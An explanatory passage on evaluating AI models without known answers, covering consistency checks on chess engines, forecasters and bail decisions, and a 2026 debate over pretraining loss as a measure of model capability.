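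Testing ideas by carrying them out is too slow for routine use. Carrying out 43 ideas took more than 4,300 hours. A brilliant idea may also fail because the person trying it makes a mistake or gives up too early. AI agents could do the work faster, but testers would have to work out whether a failure came from the idea or the agent.

### Catching a model in a contradiction

When nobody knows the right answer and testers can't wait for the outcome, they can still check a model's answers for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried this on chess, forecasts and legal decisions.

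Rotating or reflecting a chess position doesn't change its value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Researchers gave pairs of positions that differed only in this way to Leela Chess Zero, a program much stronger than any human player. It usually rated both positions about the same, but in rare cases it gave them very different values. Even a beginner can tell that at least one of those ratings must be wrong, without knowing which.

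The size of the disagreement also gives a minimum for the error. If the program gives two values, *a* and *b*, to positions with the same true value, then

larger error ≥ |*a* − *b*| / 2

If a model puts White's chance of winning at 80% in one position and 20% in its mirror image, at least one of these estimates is off by 30 percentage points or more.

The other tests used the same principle. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records sometimes implied that a record would get worse and then better, which is impossible for a record. An AI model deciding on bail sometimes released a defendant only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

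The same approach could work on parts of a long report. A tester could give a model the warehouse data twice, with the sites in a different order, and compare its estimates of what the resignations cost. If its recommendations differed, that would be harder to interpret, because two different plans can both be good.

A contradiction proves that a model has made a mistake, but passing every check proves very little. A chess program that rates every position as equal will pass all the symmetry tests, and a forecaster who always says 50% will never contradict themselves about whether an event will happen. A model that overlooks the bus timetable will overlook it whatever order the sites are listed in. The checks also cannot reward brilliance, because an original answer and a conventional one can be equally consistent.

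Later work suggests that consistency is nonetheless a useful early sign. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader could sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents, with each ticket paying one dollar if that candidate wins. At most one can win, so the trader would keep at least 20 cents. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent AI forecasters tended to get better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

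The correlation between consistency and accuracy could help testers choose among forecasters without waiting years for outcomes. But it comes from models that nobody had trained to pass consistency checks. Developers can adjust forecasts to fit together without making them more accurate, and the correlation would then become a poor guide.

### How well a model predicts text

Developers can also test a language model without a judge by measuring how well it predicts each token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen. The model learns to do this in the first stage of training, called pretraining, by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text.

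Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and notes the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for each token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

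This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (*e* to the power of −0.91), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for the measure and proposed it as a shared standard for AI developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques developers use mostly harness the intelligence gained by training a model to predict text well. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives his figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

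*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the figures, covers 13 OpenAI models tested on the same code from the company's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the acceleration at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

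Some of this may reflect how OpenAI trained and tested the models. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up and might not last.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the published figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. If GPT-4 splits a file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.91 per token, a new model that predicts the file equally well but splits it into 900 tokens will have a loss of 1.01 per token. Without a correction, the change would hide progress around 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden than it was.

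### Whether lower loss means greater ability

Loss does not depend on a rater's taste, so a model can't improve its score through flattery, and the test takes few resources to repeat. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. When one company tests its successive pretrained models on the same text, a lower loss is good evidence that the later model has learned more.

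But people use models that have had further training, including reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss does not measure the effects of that training. This is one of Jared Kaplan's main arguments against relying on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

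| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 ranks first by loss, and the other three models are almost tied. Yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o and 12 more than GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can probably do, but not the most. Good pretraining makes a certain level of ability likely, and later training can raise it much further.

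The recent acceleration also shows this gap, since neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index of capabilities had a matching jump in 2026. In a research note of 5 December that Techkoll describes, METR suggests that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way at some times and mainly through pretraining at others. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the table, in which the two models with extended reasoning, o1 and o3, score highest.

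Comparing companies by loss is even harder. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) did not compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset, because they had trained them on different data. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better, but may not write better market reports. Each company also measures loss on its own text, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

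Even with identical data, nobody knows which abilities a given loss implies. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. One model that does remarkable mathematics at a loss of 0.76 is too little evidence to forecast what a model could do at 0.70.

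Loss is also poor at detecting rare brilliance, because it averages over every token and most tokens are routine. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult insight, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 50%, compared with the previous model's 1%. If nothing else changes, the loss falls by only 0.004, about as much as the loss of OpenAI's models fell every two months before 2026.
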